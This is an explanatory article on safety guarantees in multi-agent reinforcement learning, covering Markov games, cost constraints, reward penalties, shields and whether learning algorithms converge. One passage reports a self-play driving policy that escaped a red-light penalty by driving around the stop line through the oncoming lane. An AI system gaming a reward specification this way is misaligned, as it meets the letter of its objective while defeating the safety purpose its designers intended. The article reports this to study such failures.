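# Safety guarantees and constraint satisfaction in multi-agent reinforcement learning

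## What does it mean for a team of learning agents to be safe?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (robots, vehicles or programs) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and gradually shifts towards those that earned more. Engineers have applied the method to traffic management, robot control and autonomous driving, where a mistake made while learning can wreck a machine or hurt someone. Safety has a fairly narrow meaning in this field. The designer names certain events, such as two drones touching, and wants assurance that the team will avoid them. This is harder with several agents than with one, because whether an action is safe often depends on what the others do at the same moment.

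### The Markov game

*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) introduced to reinforcement learning the model that most of the field still uses. Much of the earlier work used the Markov decision process, in which a single agent acts in an environment that responds with fixed probabilities. That model can include other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour, an assumption that fails once they learn too. A Markov game gives every agent its own actions and reward.

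*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two robots, one blue and one orange, in a corridor of six cells numbered 1 to 6. At each step, each robot moves left, moves right or stays. A robot earns 10 points when it reaches either end, and the robots cannot pass each other.

| Part of a Markov game | Meaning | In the corridor |
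|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 to n | Those who choose actions | Blue and orange |
| State s | The whole situation at one step | The cells of the two robots |
| Joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) | The combination of actions that all agents take at one step | One of 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, such as (right, stay) |
| Transition probabilities P | The chance of each next state, given the state and the joint action | (right, stay) moves blue one cell and leaves orange where it is |
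| Reward Rᵢ | What agent i earns at the step | 10 for reaching cell 1 or cell 6 |
| Discount factor γ | A weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards | 1, so no shrinking |

A policy πᵢ is agent i's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, usually by assigning a probability to each action. An agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards over a run, $\sum_t \gamma^t R_i$, and learning algorithms search for policies with a high expected return. Littman suggests reading the discount factor γ as the probability that the game continues for another step. He also points out that in many Markov games no single policy is best against every opponent, because a robot's return also depends on the other robot's policy.

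Teams differ in when the agents may pool information. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes three arrangements: a central controller throughout, no central element at any time, and central training with decentralised execution, which is the most common. Here the training program may use anything available, including the true state and the other agents' policies. Afterwards each agent acts only on its own history of observations and actions, hᵢ, so the team's joint policy is a product:

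$$\pi(a \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

The product form matters for safety because each robot chooses its action at random, independently of the others. When they act, the robots cannot agree that one will go and the other will wait, unless their earlier observations already determine this. Partial observation also makes planning far harder. Amato notes that for finite problems with a limited number of steps, computing an optimal policy takes time polynomial in the size of the system when the team knows the full state, but essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case when each agent has only its own view.

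### Reward, cost and the strength of a constraint

A designer who wants no collisions could subtract points for them, as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do in the corridor, where a collision gives a reward of −1. Alternatively, the designer can keep a second number, the cost, separate from the reward to measure how far a step violates a safety requirement. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) add costs to the Markov game in this way in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, and call the result a constrained Markov game. The designer then doesn't have to decide how many points a collision is worth. In the corridor, the cost can be 1 for every step with a collision and 0 otherwise, but the designer still has to set a limit on it.

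The weakest of the usual limits, and the most popular, is the expected-cost constraint. It caps the average total cost at a budget d:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Its popularity has a technical reason, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain: total cost has the same additive form as the return, so an algorithm can put a price on cost and fold it into the quantity it already maximises (the Lagrangian method). A chance constraint instead caps the probability that a run ever goes wrong:

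$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\, s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t \,\big] \le \delta$$

A hard constraint allows no violation at any step of any possible run. In probabilities, this reads

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\, c(s_t, a_t) = 0 \,\big] = 1 \quad \text{for all } t$$

and in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, it becomes $\Box \neg \textit{unsafe}$, "always not unsafe". ElSayed-Aly and colleagues spell out "unsafe" for the corridor. It covers both robots being in one cell, and also the three joint actions that drive neighbouring robots into each other: one moves in while the other stays (two cases), or both move in. The temporal-logic version contains no probabilities at all. To check it one needs to know which transitions can happen, and it makes no difference how likely they are.

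Suppose blue now starts in cell 3 and orange in cell 5, with cell 4 empty between them. Each robot's policy is to step inward with probability 0.1 or outward with probability 0.9, then head for its own end, cell 1 for blue and cell 6 for orange. The robots collide only if both step inward, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the expected number of collisions per run is 0.01. The policy therefore meets a budget of 0.05, and it also meets a chance constraint of 0.05. It fails the hard constraint because both robots could step into cell 4 at once. Over 10,000 runs, we would expect about 100 collisions.

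In this example the mean and the probability coincide, which they need not do. Wachi and colleagues give the general relation for an undiscounted count:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi[\text{ever unsafe}] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps per run to 0.05 guarantees at most a 5% chance that a run enters an unsafe state. This limit may be stricter than necessary, since a run that spends fifty steps in an unsafe state counts fifty times. A 5% chance constraint does not guarantee that the expected number of unsafe steps stays below 0.05. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the two constraints as not equivalent, although with a suitable cost, the expected-cost constraint implies the chance constraint.

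A budget on the expected number of collisions per run also limits the probability that a run has any collision, but that limit is uninformative when the budget is 1 or more, because a probability never exceeds 1. If the budget is one collision per run, a policy that collides exactly once in every run meets it. So does a policy whose robots jam against each other for a hundred steps in one run out of a hundred, if each of those steps counts as a collision and the other runs have none. Designers who care about the difference can constrain a risk measure such as conditional value at risk, which here is the average number of collisions over the worst fraction of runs. Over the worst 1% of runs, that average is 1 for the first policy and 100 for the second.

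Discounting also makes the expected cost differ from the probability of an accident. With a discount factor of 0.99, an accident at step 200 enters the sum with a weight of about 0.13, so a discounted budget of 0.01 would allow about a 7.5% chance of an accident at that step. Kushwaha and colleagues put "essentially" in quotation marks when they equate discounted cost with the probability of failure, and that caution is justified over long runs.

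Some requirements set a budget that must never be exceeded. A delivery robot, for example, may have to stay within a fixed amount of battery use on every trip. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn such a requirement into a constraint on each step. The algorithm includes the remaining budget in the state, subtracts what each step uses, and requires that no step use more than what is left. Guaranteeing that the budget is never exceeded usually lowers reward, since a stricter constraint leaves the policy fewer options.

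### Constraints that several agents share

A speed limit on one robot is an individual constraint, which that robot can check and satisfy on its own. Keeping robots apart is a coupled constraint, because whether the team satisfies it depends on the actions of several agents together. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, use this distinction to divide safety properties into local and global ones. They count obstacle avoidance and limits on speed or torque as local, and collision avoidance between agents as global. They write collision avoidance as a condition on every pair of positions, $\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert > r$ for all $i \ne j$, where $r$ is the required distance. Their other global example is a communication network that must stay connected. This can't be written as a separate condition on each pair, because whether the network needs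 a link between two robots depends on where all the others are.

A low collision rate for each pair of agents can still mean a high rate for a large team, because the number of pairs grows quickly. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents have 45 pairs that may collide and 100 agents have 4,950. Suppose each pair has a 0.1% chance of colliding during a run and, for simplicity, that the pairs are independent. The chance of at least one collision is then about 4.4% with 10 agents and above 99% with 100.

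The corridor shows why a designer cannot simply divide a coupled constraint among the agents. With blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 5, all nine joint actions are safe except (right, left). No pair of separate rules, one for each robot, permits exactly the eight safe ones. The designer has to forbid blue to move right or forbid orange to move left, and either rule also excludes two safe joint actions. If each robot can see only the neighbouring cell, neither knows that the other is there, so one of them must not move inward whenever it sees no robot.

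Kushwaha and colleagues make the same point in terms of cost. When unsafe events are local to an agent, the total cost splits into a sum $\sum_i c_i(s, a_i)$ and each agent can limit its own term. Collision costs do not split because they depend on the agents' joint configuration. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses a typical modern formulation, in which one non-negative cost depends on the state and the joint action, and one budget per episode covers the whole team. Each agent still acts on its own observations, and none can compute the cost alone.

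### States from which safety is already lost

A safety violation can become unavoidable some time before it occurs. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which is 100 m at 20 m/s with braking of 2 m/s². If an obstacle is 80 m ahead, the car will hit it at almost 9 m/s about five and a half seconds later, even if it starts braking fully now. Yet a cost that registers only contact is still zero when the braking starts.

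Garg and colleagues define a multi-agent system as safe with respect to a set of states if every run that starts in the set stays in it forever. The set "not touching the obstacle" fails this test because it contains the car at 80 m. The designer has to shrink it to the invariant safe set, the states from which safety can be kept forever. A state belongs to this set if it is safe now and some joint action exists after which every possible next state also belongs to the set. For the car, these are the states in which the remaining distance is at least the stopping distance, v²/(2b). Game theorists call this set a winning region, as do ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, and control engineers call it a controlled invariant set. A controller that keeps the system inside the set from the start satisfies the hard constraint, so many of the methods with the strongest guarantees begin by computing or approximating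 the set. A shield, for example, blocks the actions that could lead out of it.

With several agents, the invariant safe set depends on whose actions one controls. If a single controller governs both robots in the corridor, the set contains every collision-free state, since both robots can always stay where they are. If blue must remain safe whatever orange does, the set is empty, because orange can keep advancing until blue is trapped in an end cell. Guarantees for an individual agent therefore nearly always depend on some assumption about how the others behave.

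### Four questions to ask of any guarantee

Papers use the word "safe" for all of the properties above, so a reader needs to know which property a safety claim concerns, in which phase it holds, what it assumes, and how certain it is. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to start with because it involves a single agent and states its conditions in full. Its algorithm learns several plausible models of the environment and accepts only policies that satisfy the constraint in all of them.

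The abstract describes safety throughout the learning process. Formally, this means that the policy used in each episode has an expected total cost of at most d, so the cost of an individual episode may exceed d without contradicting the theorem.

The guarantee applies during training as well as afterward, which is unusual for a constraint on expected total cost. In the table of algorithms that Wachi and colleagues compiled, only one of the online methods for this kind of constraint, DOPE, guarantees safety during training, compared with nine of the ten methods for constraints that must hold at every step with probability 1. Safety during training matters less in a simulator, where centralized training often takes place and crashes do no damage, than it does for agents that must learn in the field.

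Vignola and colleagues state that no policy can be certified as safe without some structural knowledge of the environment. They assume Gaussian noise, a prior model whose error has a known bound, sufficiently smooth dynamics, and at least one policy that keeps a margin below the cost limit under every model they consider possible. The theorem does not show that these conditions hold in a real system. According to Garg and colleagues' comparison of methods for multi-robot systems, constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning has guarantees in theory but not in practice, while shielding has them in both if the dynamics are known.

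Vignola and colleagues guarantee, with high probability over the learning process, that the learned policy stays within the safety limit only on average over runs. Learning can therefore still produce a policy that breaks the limit, and even a policy that meets it on average can exceed it in a single run. The proof also requires a minimum number of sampled models, which can be very large. They report that far fewer were enough to obtain safe policies in their experiments, but the theorem does not cover those smaller samples.

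## Why is a penalty in the reward not enough?

The usual way to discourage accidents is to subtract points for them. The designer keeps an ordinary learning algorithm and changes only the reward, which in the notation of *FAITH* (2026) becomes

$$r_\beta(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta\,\max\{h(s),\, 0\}$$

Here h(s) is positive when state s violates the safety requirement, and β is the weight of the penalty. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars this way. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 each for colliding and for leaving the road.

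Such numbers determine how much task reward it takes to offset a crash. Cars in that simulator keep driving after a crash, so a car that crashes once and still arrives scores 0.25 points, while a car that waits safely and never arrives scores 0. The reward penalizes crashes but doesn't rule them out.

### Rare accidents and the variance of the return

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, explain why the penalty is hard to set when accidents are rare and severe. They consider a car that learns to overtake. A run without an accident has a return between −1 and 1, depending on how well the car overtakes, and a run with an accident has a return of −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the expected return by pr. With p = 0.00001 and r = 100, that is 0.001, so a reckless policy that overtakes slightly more often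 will score higher than a careful one. For accidents to weigh as much as the ordinary return, r must be about 1/p, here 100,000, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask for a penalty well above that.

A penalty of this size makes the return extremely noisy. Variance is the mean of the squared return minus the square of the mean return. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the mean square, and the mean return is at most pr + (1 − p) in size, so

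$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \ge pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \approx pr^2$$

When r = 1/p, the term pr² equals 1/p. For p = 0.00001 and r = 100,000, the variance is therefore about 100,000 and the standard deviation about 316, although nearly every episode returns between −1 and 1. The standard error of an average over n episodes is √(variance/n), so reducing it to 0.1 takes 100,000/0.01, or 10 million, episodes. Without accidents, the variance would be at most 1, and 100 episodes would be enough.

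A smaller sample usually makes the policy look safer than it is. A batch of 10,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no accident, and then the penalty doesn't affect the average. In most of the other batches, one accident lowers the average by 10 points, ten times the true expected penalty. Policy-gradient algorithms have to work from such batches, because they use sampled runs to estimate which small change to the policy would raise the expected return. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes the same problem in driving: most of the data are ordinary traffic that contributes little to the estimate, and the few crashes and near misses that matter make its variance large.

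A standard remedy for noisy returns is to subtract a baseline, a running estimate of the expected return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would also depend on the rare accidents and be just as hard to estimate. They also point out that if accidents have probability p, an algorithm must sample 1/p runs on average to encounter its first one. They give one in a billion as an example of an acceptable accident probability. At that probability, with a penalty of a billion, reaching the same precision of 0.1 would take 100 billion episodes.

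The calculation assumes that the agent is penalised only when an accident happens. Designers can also penalise the more common events that precede accidents. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes racing drones that lose points for flying too close to an opponent, as well as for hitting one. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that a driving agent learned safe policies from such continuous signals with the crash penalty set to zero. These signals reduce the need to sample crashes, but the designer then relies on a substitute for crashes, and a penalty for closeness also discourages close passes that are safe.

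### What happens when the penalty rises

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested the traditional practice of raising the collision penalty until collisions become negligible. Two agents crossed a small grid map, each from its own start to its own target. An agent lost 1 point for each move and 10 for hitting a wall, and gained 100 for reaching its target. The researchers varied the penalty for hitting the other agent and compared two learning algorithms. In independent Q-learning, each agent estimates the value of its own actions and ignores the other agent. In CQ-learning, an agent takes the other into account only where it has detected conflicts.

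With independent Q-learning, none of the penalties tested ensured an evaluation without collisions, and the agents took many more steps to reach their targets as the penalty rose. On two of the four maps, MIT and SUNY, the agents learned to give up on the targets altogether. CQ-learning did better, with collisions falling quickly at fairly low penalties, but not to zero. The table gives the results of the main comparison, averaged over ten independent runs of 1,000 training episodes each. In this set-up, the penalty for a collision between agents is 30 points.

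| Map | Fewest possible steps | Independent Q-learning, steps | Independent Q-learning, collisions | CQ-learning, steps | CQ-learning, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 30.35 | 20.30 | 8.66 | 0.40 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 46.58 | 11.60 | 10.96 | 0.20 |
| MIT | 18 | 20.84 | 0.00 | 42.93 | 0.90 |
| SUNY | 10 | 34.80 | 72.60 | 13.97 | 0.30 |

The collision counts appear to be totals over a run's ten evaluation episodes, because 72.6 collisions would not fit into one episode of about 35 steps. The agents still chose 5% of their actions at random during evaluation, so some collisions may come from that randomness rather than their learned policies. The algorithms are also old and the maps very small, so the results are weak evidence of what a modern learner could achieve there. However, agents act with the same randomness whenever they explore, and a penalty can't stop those random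 actions from causing collisions, while a shield can. With a shield, CQ-learning had no collisions on any map.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues recorded far more collisions during training in a second set of tests, in which four agents moved through a shared space and lost 1 point per collision. The agents learned with MADDPG, a neural-network algorithm with central training and decentralised execution. Without shields, they had about 207 collisions over 20,000 training episodes in one layout and 14,419 in the other. In the second layout, they also earned more reward than agents with shields, even after the collision penalties were subtracted.

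A small game shows why a higher penalty can stop agents from doing their task before it stops the collisions. As in the corridor, two robots have one free cell between them, but now a robot that enters it alone earns 1, a robot that waits earns 0, and if both enter, each loses C. Suppose both use the same policy and enter with probability q. Neither gains by changing its own policy alone (a Nash equilibrium) only if entering and waiting are worth the same:

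$$(1-q)\cdot 1 - qC = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+C}$$

With C = 9, each robot enters 10% of the time, which gives the same 1% collision rate as in the corridor. With C = 99, they collide in 0.01% of attempts, but the cell stays empty 98% of the time. No finite penalty brings the collision probability to zero. The robots could avoid collisions entirely if one always entered and the other always waited, but the penalty doesn't determine which robot does which.

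Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a case in which no fixed penalty weight produces the right answer, even with a single decision-maker. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε. The solution is at sin x = ε. If a penalty of c sin x replaces the limit, any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. The example is not a reinforcement-learning problem, and for convex problems the right weight does exist. Even then, the designer has to find it, usually by repeated training. In one of their examples, a search for the weight that would make a neural network half as dense took seven complete runs.

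### Where a penalty is enough

Penalties need no model of the environment, work with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, and add almost no computation to a training step. Ramirez and colleagues themselves consider them suitable for preferences that a designer is willing to trade off. The cars of Cornelisse and colleagues, for example, are meant to populate simulators in which engineers test other vehicles. On 10,000 unseen traffic scenes of nine seconds each, an average of 0.44% of the cars in a scene collided and 0.31% left the road. That would mean roughly one collision per half hour of driving on a real street, but in a simulator it adds only a little noise to the tests, and the designers can tune the weights to get the collision rate they want.

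Penalties also have a theoretical defence. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, in a deterministic system, any penalty above some finite size makes the optimal controller both safe and as good as any safe controller can be. A rough bound shows why. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and a system that leaves the invariant safe set crashes within 100 steps. The total discounted rewards of two runs, before any penalty, can differ by at most 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. A penalty that arrives after 100 steps keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its weight. Any penalty above about 546 therefore outweighs whatever the system could gain by leaving the set. The penalty need not be near 100,000 because a deterministic system is certain to crash once it leaves the set, so the penalty is not multiplied by a small probability.

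The theorem concerns the optimal controller, which an algorithm does not yet have while it is still learning. Massiani and colleagues add that designers often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and that an arbitrarily large one may hinder exploration and numerical computation. *CSPO* (2026) likewise warns that large penalties can increase the variance of gradient estimates and produce overly cautious behaviour. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the result to a learning objective that rewards some randomness in the policy, for which a large enough penalty yields approximate safety. The theorem does not cover the two robots at the free cell, because Massiani and colleagues assume one controller in a deterministic system, and each robot faces another that acts at random.

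The best practical evidence for penalties comes from Gigaflow, a driving simulator built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to drive all the simulator's vehicles, with randomly varied penalty weights across agents for collisions and running red lights. After 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. Cornelisse and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States, although real crashes and simulated incidents are not the same thing.

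Gigaflow weakens the variance argument because it simulates 42 years of driving per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' episodes last about 25 seconds, so 10 million of them amount to about eight years of driving, which Gigaflow could simulate in about 11 minutes. At an accident probability of one in a billion, by the same calculation, a single estimate for a single policy would take about 79 days. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also discard up to 80% of the samples, those from which the policy has least to learn, so that unusual situations count for more.

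All of this evidence comes from simulated traffic, and results can differ in other traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports on driving policies trained against copies of themselves for up to 100 billion agent steps. Their at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high against cars that followed a standard rule-based model as against their own copies, and further training did not steadily reduce it. The paper credits Gigaflow's varied reward weights with overcoming this weakness. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy among rule-based cars and judged that only five of its 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios were both avoidable and its fault.

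Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach with policies a tenth of the size and a map of Tartu in Estonia. On one set of test routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, against Gigaflow's 93. The penalty for running a red light applied to crossing a stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. One policy avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that they inspected. A hard constraint on crossing the same line would have left the same gap, because the fault was in how the rule was defined.

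### Requirements that leave no room for a trade

Regulators of automated vehicles ask for evidence that a weight in a reward cannot supply. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. They must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring it after deployment (UN News, 2026). A related draft from January set the standard at the level of "a competent and careful human driver" (quoted in Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

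None of this is a hard constraint in the mathematical sense, because "no unreasonable risk" allows some risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft does not prescribe a single performance figure either. A manufacturer could in principle use test results and monitoring to build a safety case for a policy trained with penalties, but the penalty weight would add little to that case. Ramirez and colleagues observe that others can check and contest a stated limit, whereas an engineer can relax a requirement by lowering a penalty and describe the change as tuning.

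Outside road traffic, whether a penalty is enough depends more on the particular accident than on the industry. If two warehouse robots bump into each other at walking pace, a designer can reasonably base the penalty on the repair cost. A designer can't reasonably do the same for a robot that hits a worker or a drone that falls on a crowd. In a power grid, one overloaded line can disconnect and push its load onto neighbouring lines, so a brief violation may spread well beyond where it began.

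For such cases, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose enforcing safety outside the learned part of the policy. The learned part chooses only what they call desires: a target speed, a position in the lane, and which other cars to give way to. A planner that involves no learning then searches for the path that best fits these desires, subject to hard constraints. The path must stay on the road, and it must not come close to the predicted position of any other car at about the same time. If the planner prevents every accident, the return stays between −1 and 1, and the learner needs 100 episodes instead of 10 million. They demonstrated the design on a junction where cars merge from both sides, but they used proprietary software and did not claim that others could reproduce the experiment. Safety also depends on the accuracy of the predictions, because the planner avoids only the predicted positions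 of other cars.

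## Do common multi-agent learning algorithms converge?

The theorem in defence of large penalties assumes that learning has already found the optimal controller, but several agents learning at once may never settle on any policies. An algorithm converges if its policies approach a fixed target and stay there. In a Markov game, the target is usually a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Convergence matters for safety because test results describe only the policies tested, so they stop applying if training keeps changing those policies. The common algorithms provably converge in a few classes of games and provably fail to converge in some other, quite simple games. A team that does converge can still end up in an unsafe equilibrium.

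### Why each agent's environment keeps changing

As long as the other agents follow fixed policies, agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the transition probabilities

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the others and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. These policies appear on the right-hand side, so the agent's environment changes whenever the others learn. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

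Suppose blue is in cell 3 of the corridor, orange is in cell 5, and orange steps inward 90% of the time. If blue moves right, it collides with probability 0.9. Orange then learns to step inward only 10% of the time, so the collision probability for the same move falls to 0.1. Blue's earlier experience now overstates the danger ninefold, although the corridor has not changed. Blue will learn that the middle cell is usually free and enter it more often, which makes orange's experience out of date too.

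### Four common algorithms

In independent Q-learning, each agent keeps a table or network Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) estimating the return from each of its own actions. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards $r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s', a')$, the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, note that the convergence proof for a single agent needs fixed transition probabilities, which independent learners do not have. They add that modern versions of Q-learning replay old steps from memory, which come from an environment with different opponents. There is no general convergence guarantee, though a Q-learning method converges in two-player zero-sum games, according to *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent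 Chains* (2026).

Independent policy gradient skips the table. Each agent has adjustable parameters θᵢ that determine its policy, and it repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that would raise its own return if the others stayed as they are:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_n)$$

Here Jᵢ is agent i's expected return and η is the step size. The other agents take their own steps at the same time. Theorists have proved convergence for zero-sum games and for the potential games described below, but not for games in general.

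Lowe and colleagues designed MADDPG to reduce non-stationarity during training. Each agent has an actor, which chooses its action from its own observations, and a critic, which estimates its return from the observations and actions of all agents. Because the critic receives every agent's action, the transition probabilities it faces, P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), stay the same when the policies change. This makes the critic's learning problem more stable, but the actors still adapt to one another. The agents use only their actors after training, so execution is decentralised. Lowe and colleagues support the method with experiments but do not prove that it converges. Amato describes MADDPG itself as no longer widely used, although the central critic has become common.

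MAPPO is a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that discourages large policy changes between updates. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compares MAPPO, whose value function uses global information during training, with IPPO, in which each agent has only local information. Both did as well as more complicated algorithms on most of the tasks. These results are empirical and don't prove that either algorithm converges.

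PPO discourages large changes by clipping its objective, so that an agent gains nothing in a single update from changing an action's probability by more than a set percentage, say 20%. The clipping applies to each agent separately. If two robots each raise their probability of entering a cell from 0.10 to 0.12, the probability that both enter rises from 1% to 1.44%, an increase of 44%. With ten agents, the probability of a joint action could grow by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, while every agent stays within its 20% limit.

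### Circling around an equilibrium

A game with two numbers is enough to show learners moving away from an equilibrium. One player chooses x and wants xy to be small, while the other chooses y and wants it to be large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time,

$$x' = x - 0.1\,y, \qquad y' = y + 0.1\,x$$

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = 1.01(x² + y²), so each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01, or about 1.005. After 100 steps the distance has grown by about 64%. The players circle the equilibrium once every 63 steps, and their distance from it grows by about 37% per round. A step size of 0.01 cuts this growth to about 3% per round but does not stop it.

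Both players follow policy gradient exactly, with perfect gradients and no noise, but each responds to where the other was. The extragradient method corrects for this by having each player compute a trial step, then step from its original position using the gradient at the trial point. In this game, that changes the factor from 1.005 to about 0.995, so the distance shrinks by 39% in 100 steps. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, notes that extragradient and similar methods converge in games given by a single payoff table if the players receive full gradients. Agents in a Markov game usually learn only from sampled rewards.

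### Average policies and the policy that runs

Many convergence theorems concern the average of all the policies the players have used, rather than their latest policies. In the game above, players who start at x = 1, y = 0 are 1.64 away from the equilibrium after 100 steps, but the average of their positions is 0.26 away. With this fixed step size, the average eventually moves away too. Algorithms with suitable step sizes can make the average converge while the players keep circling.

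The best-known convergence theorem involves regret, the difference between the reward an agent received and the reward the best fixed action would have given it in hindsight. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, recall that in a one-step game, if every agent's average regret goes to zero, their average joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint actions under which no agent would do better by ignoring it and committing to one action in advance. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, it allows the agents' choices to depend on one another.

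Average behavior during training is a poor guide to safety. For example, the two robots that share one free cell might both learn to wait for nine rounds and enter in the tenth, then repeat this pattern. Each robot enters 10% of the time on average. Two robots that independently followed this average would collide in 1% of rounds, but the robots in training collide in 10%. If an engineer stops training in a tenth round, the deployed robots will collide every time.

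An engineer could deploy the average instead of the last policies, but how to do so depends on which average the theorem covers. If it covers average joint play, the robots must all use their policies from one past round, drawn at random. This reproduces the 10% collision rate and requires shared randomness. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) explains this requirement for V-learning, a family of algorithms whose agents must pick a common point in their learning history before they act. Under decentralised execution, each robot would draw its own round, and the theorem would no longer describe their behaviour. Safety constraints apply to the policies that run, so the useful guarantee is last-iterate convergence, meaning that the current policies themselves approach the equilibrium.

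### Games in which convergence fails or takes too long

Linear-quadratic games are about the simplest Markov games with continuous states and actions. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' controls, and each player minimises a quadratic cost. With one player, policy gradient finds the optimal controller. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows that with several players, policy gradient may not converge even when it starts next to an equilibrium.

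They first prove that all the players' gradients are zero only at Nash equilibria, so if the players settle, they settle at one. But some of these equilibria are saddle points, which attract the players in some directions and repel them in others. Players who start at random near a saddle point will almost surely leave it. In one example, the four eigenvalues that describe the gradients near the equilibrium are 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. A step of size 0.05 multiplies a small displacement by 1 − 0.05λ, where λ is the eigenvalue for its direction. With each step, the displacement shrinks by more than half in the first direction but grows by about 1% in the third, where it doubles in about 66 steps.

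Mazumdar and colleagues then looked for such games by random search. For each setting of the cost and control parameters, they generated 1,000 two-player games and found that between 0% and 25% had an equilibrium that policy gradient avoids. When they ran the algorithm from close to the equilibrium in two of these games, the players' policies entered a stable cycle. Averaging the policies did not give the equilibrium either. These cycles can persist however small the steps are, unlike the oscillations in ordinary optimisation that a smaller step size removes.

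Convergence depends on the algorithm and the type of game. When two players have opposite costs, their equilibria are never saddle points of this kind. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves convergence from any stabilising start if one player leads and the other responds. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) cites a proof that natural policy gradient, which rescales each step, converges in linear-quadratic games with any number of players over a finite number of steps. That proof is compatible with the result of Mazumdar and colleagues, who studied plain policy gradient over an infinite horizon.

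Foster and colleagues showed more broadly that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm run independently by every agent can drive each agent's regret to zero in all Markov games. For two players whose policies depend only on the current state, a polynomial-time algorithm that did so would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, a class for which no general fast method is known or expected. For three players, the result also covers policies that depend on the whole history.

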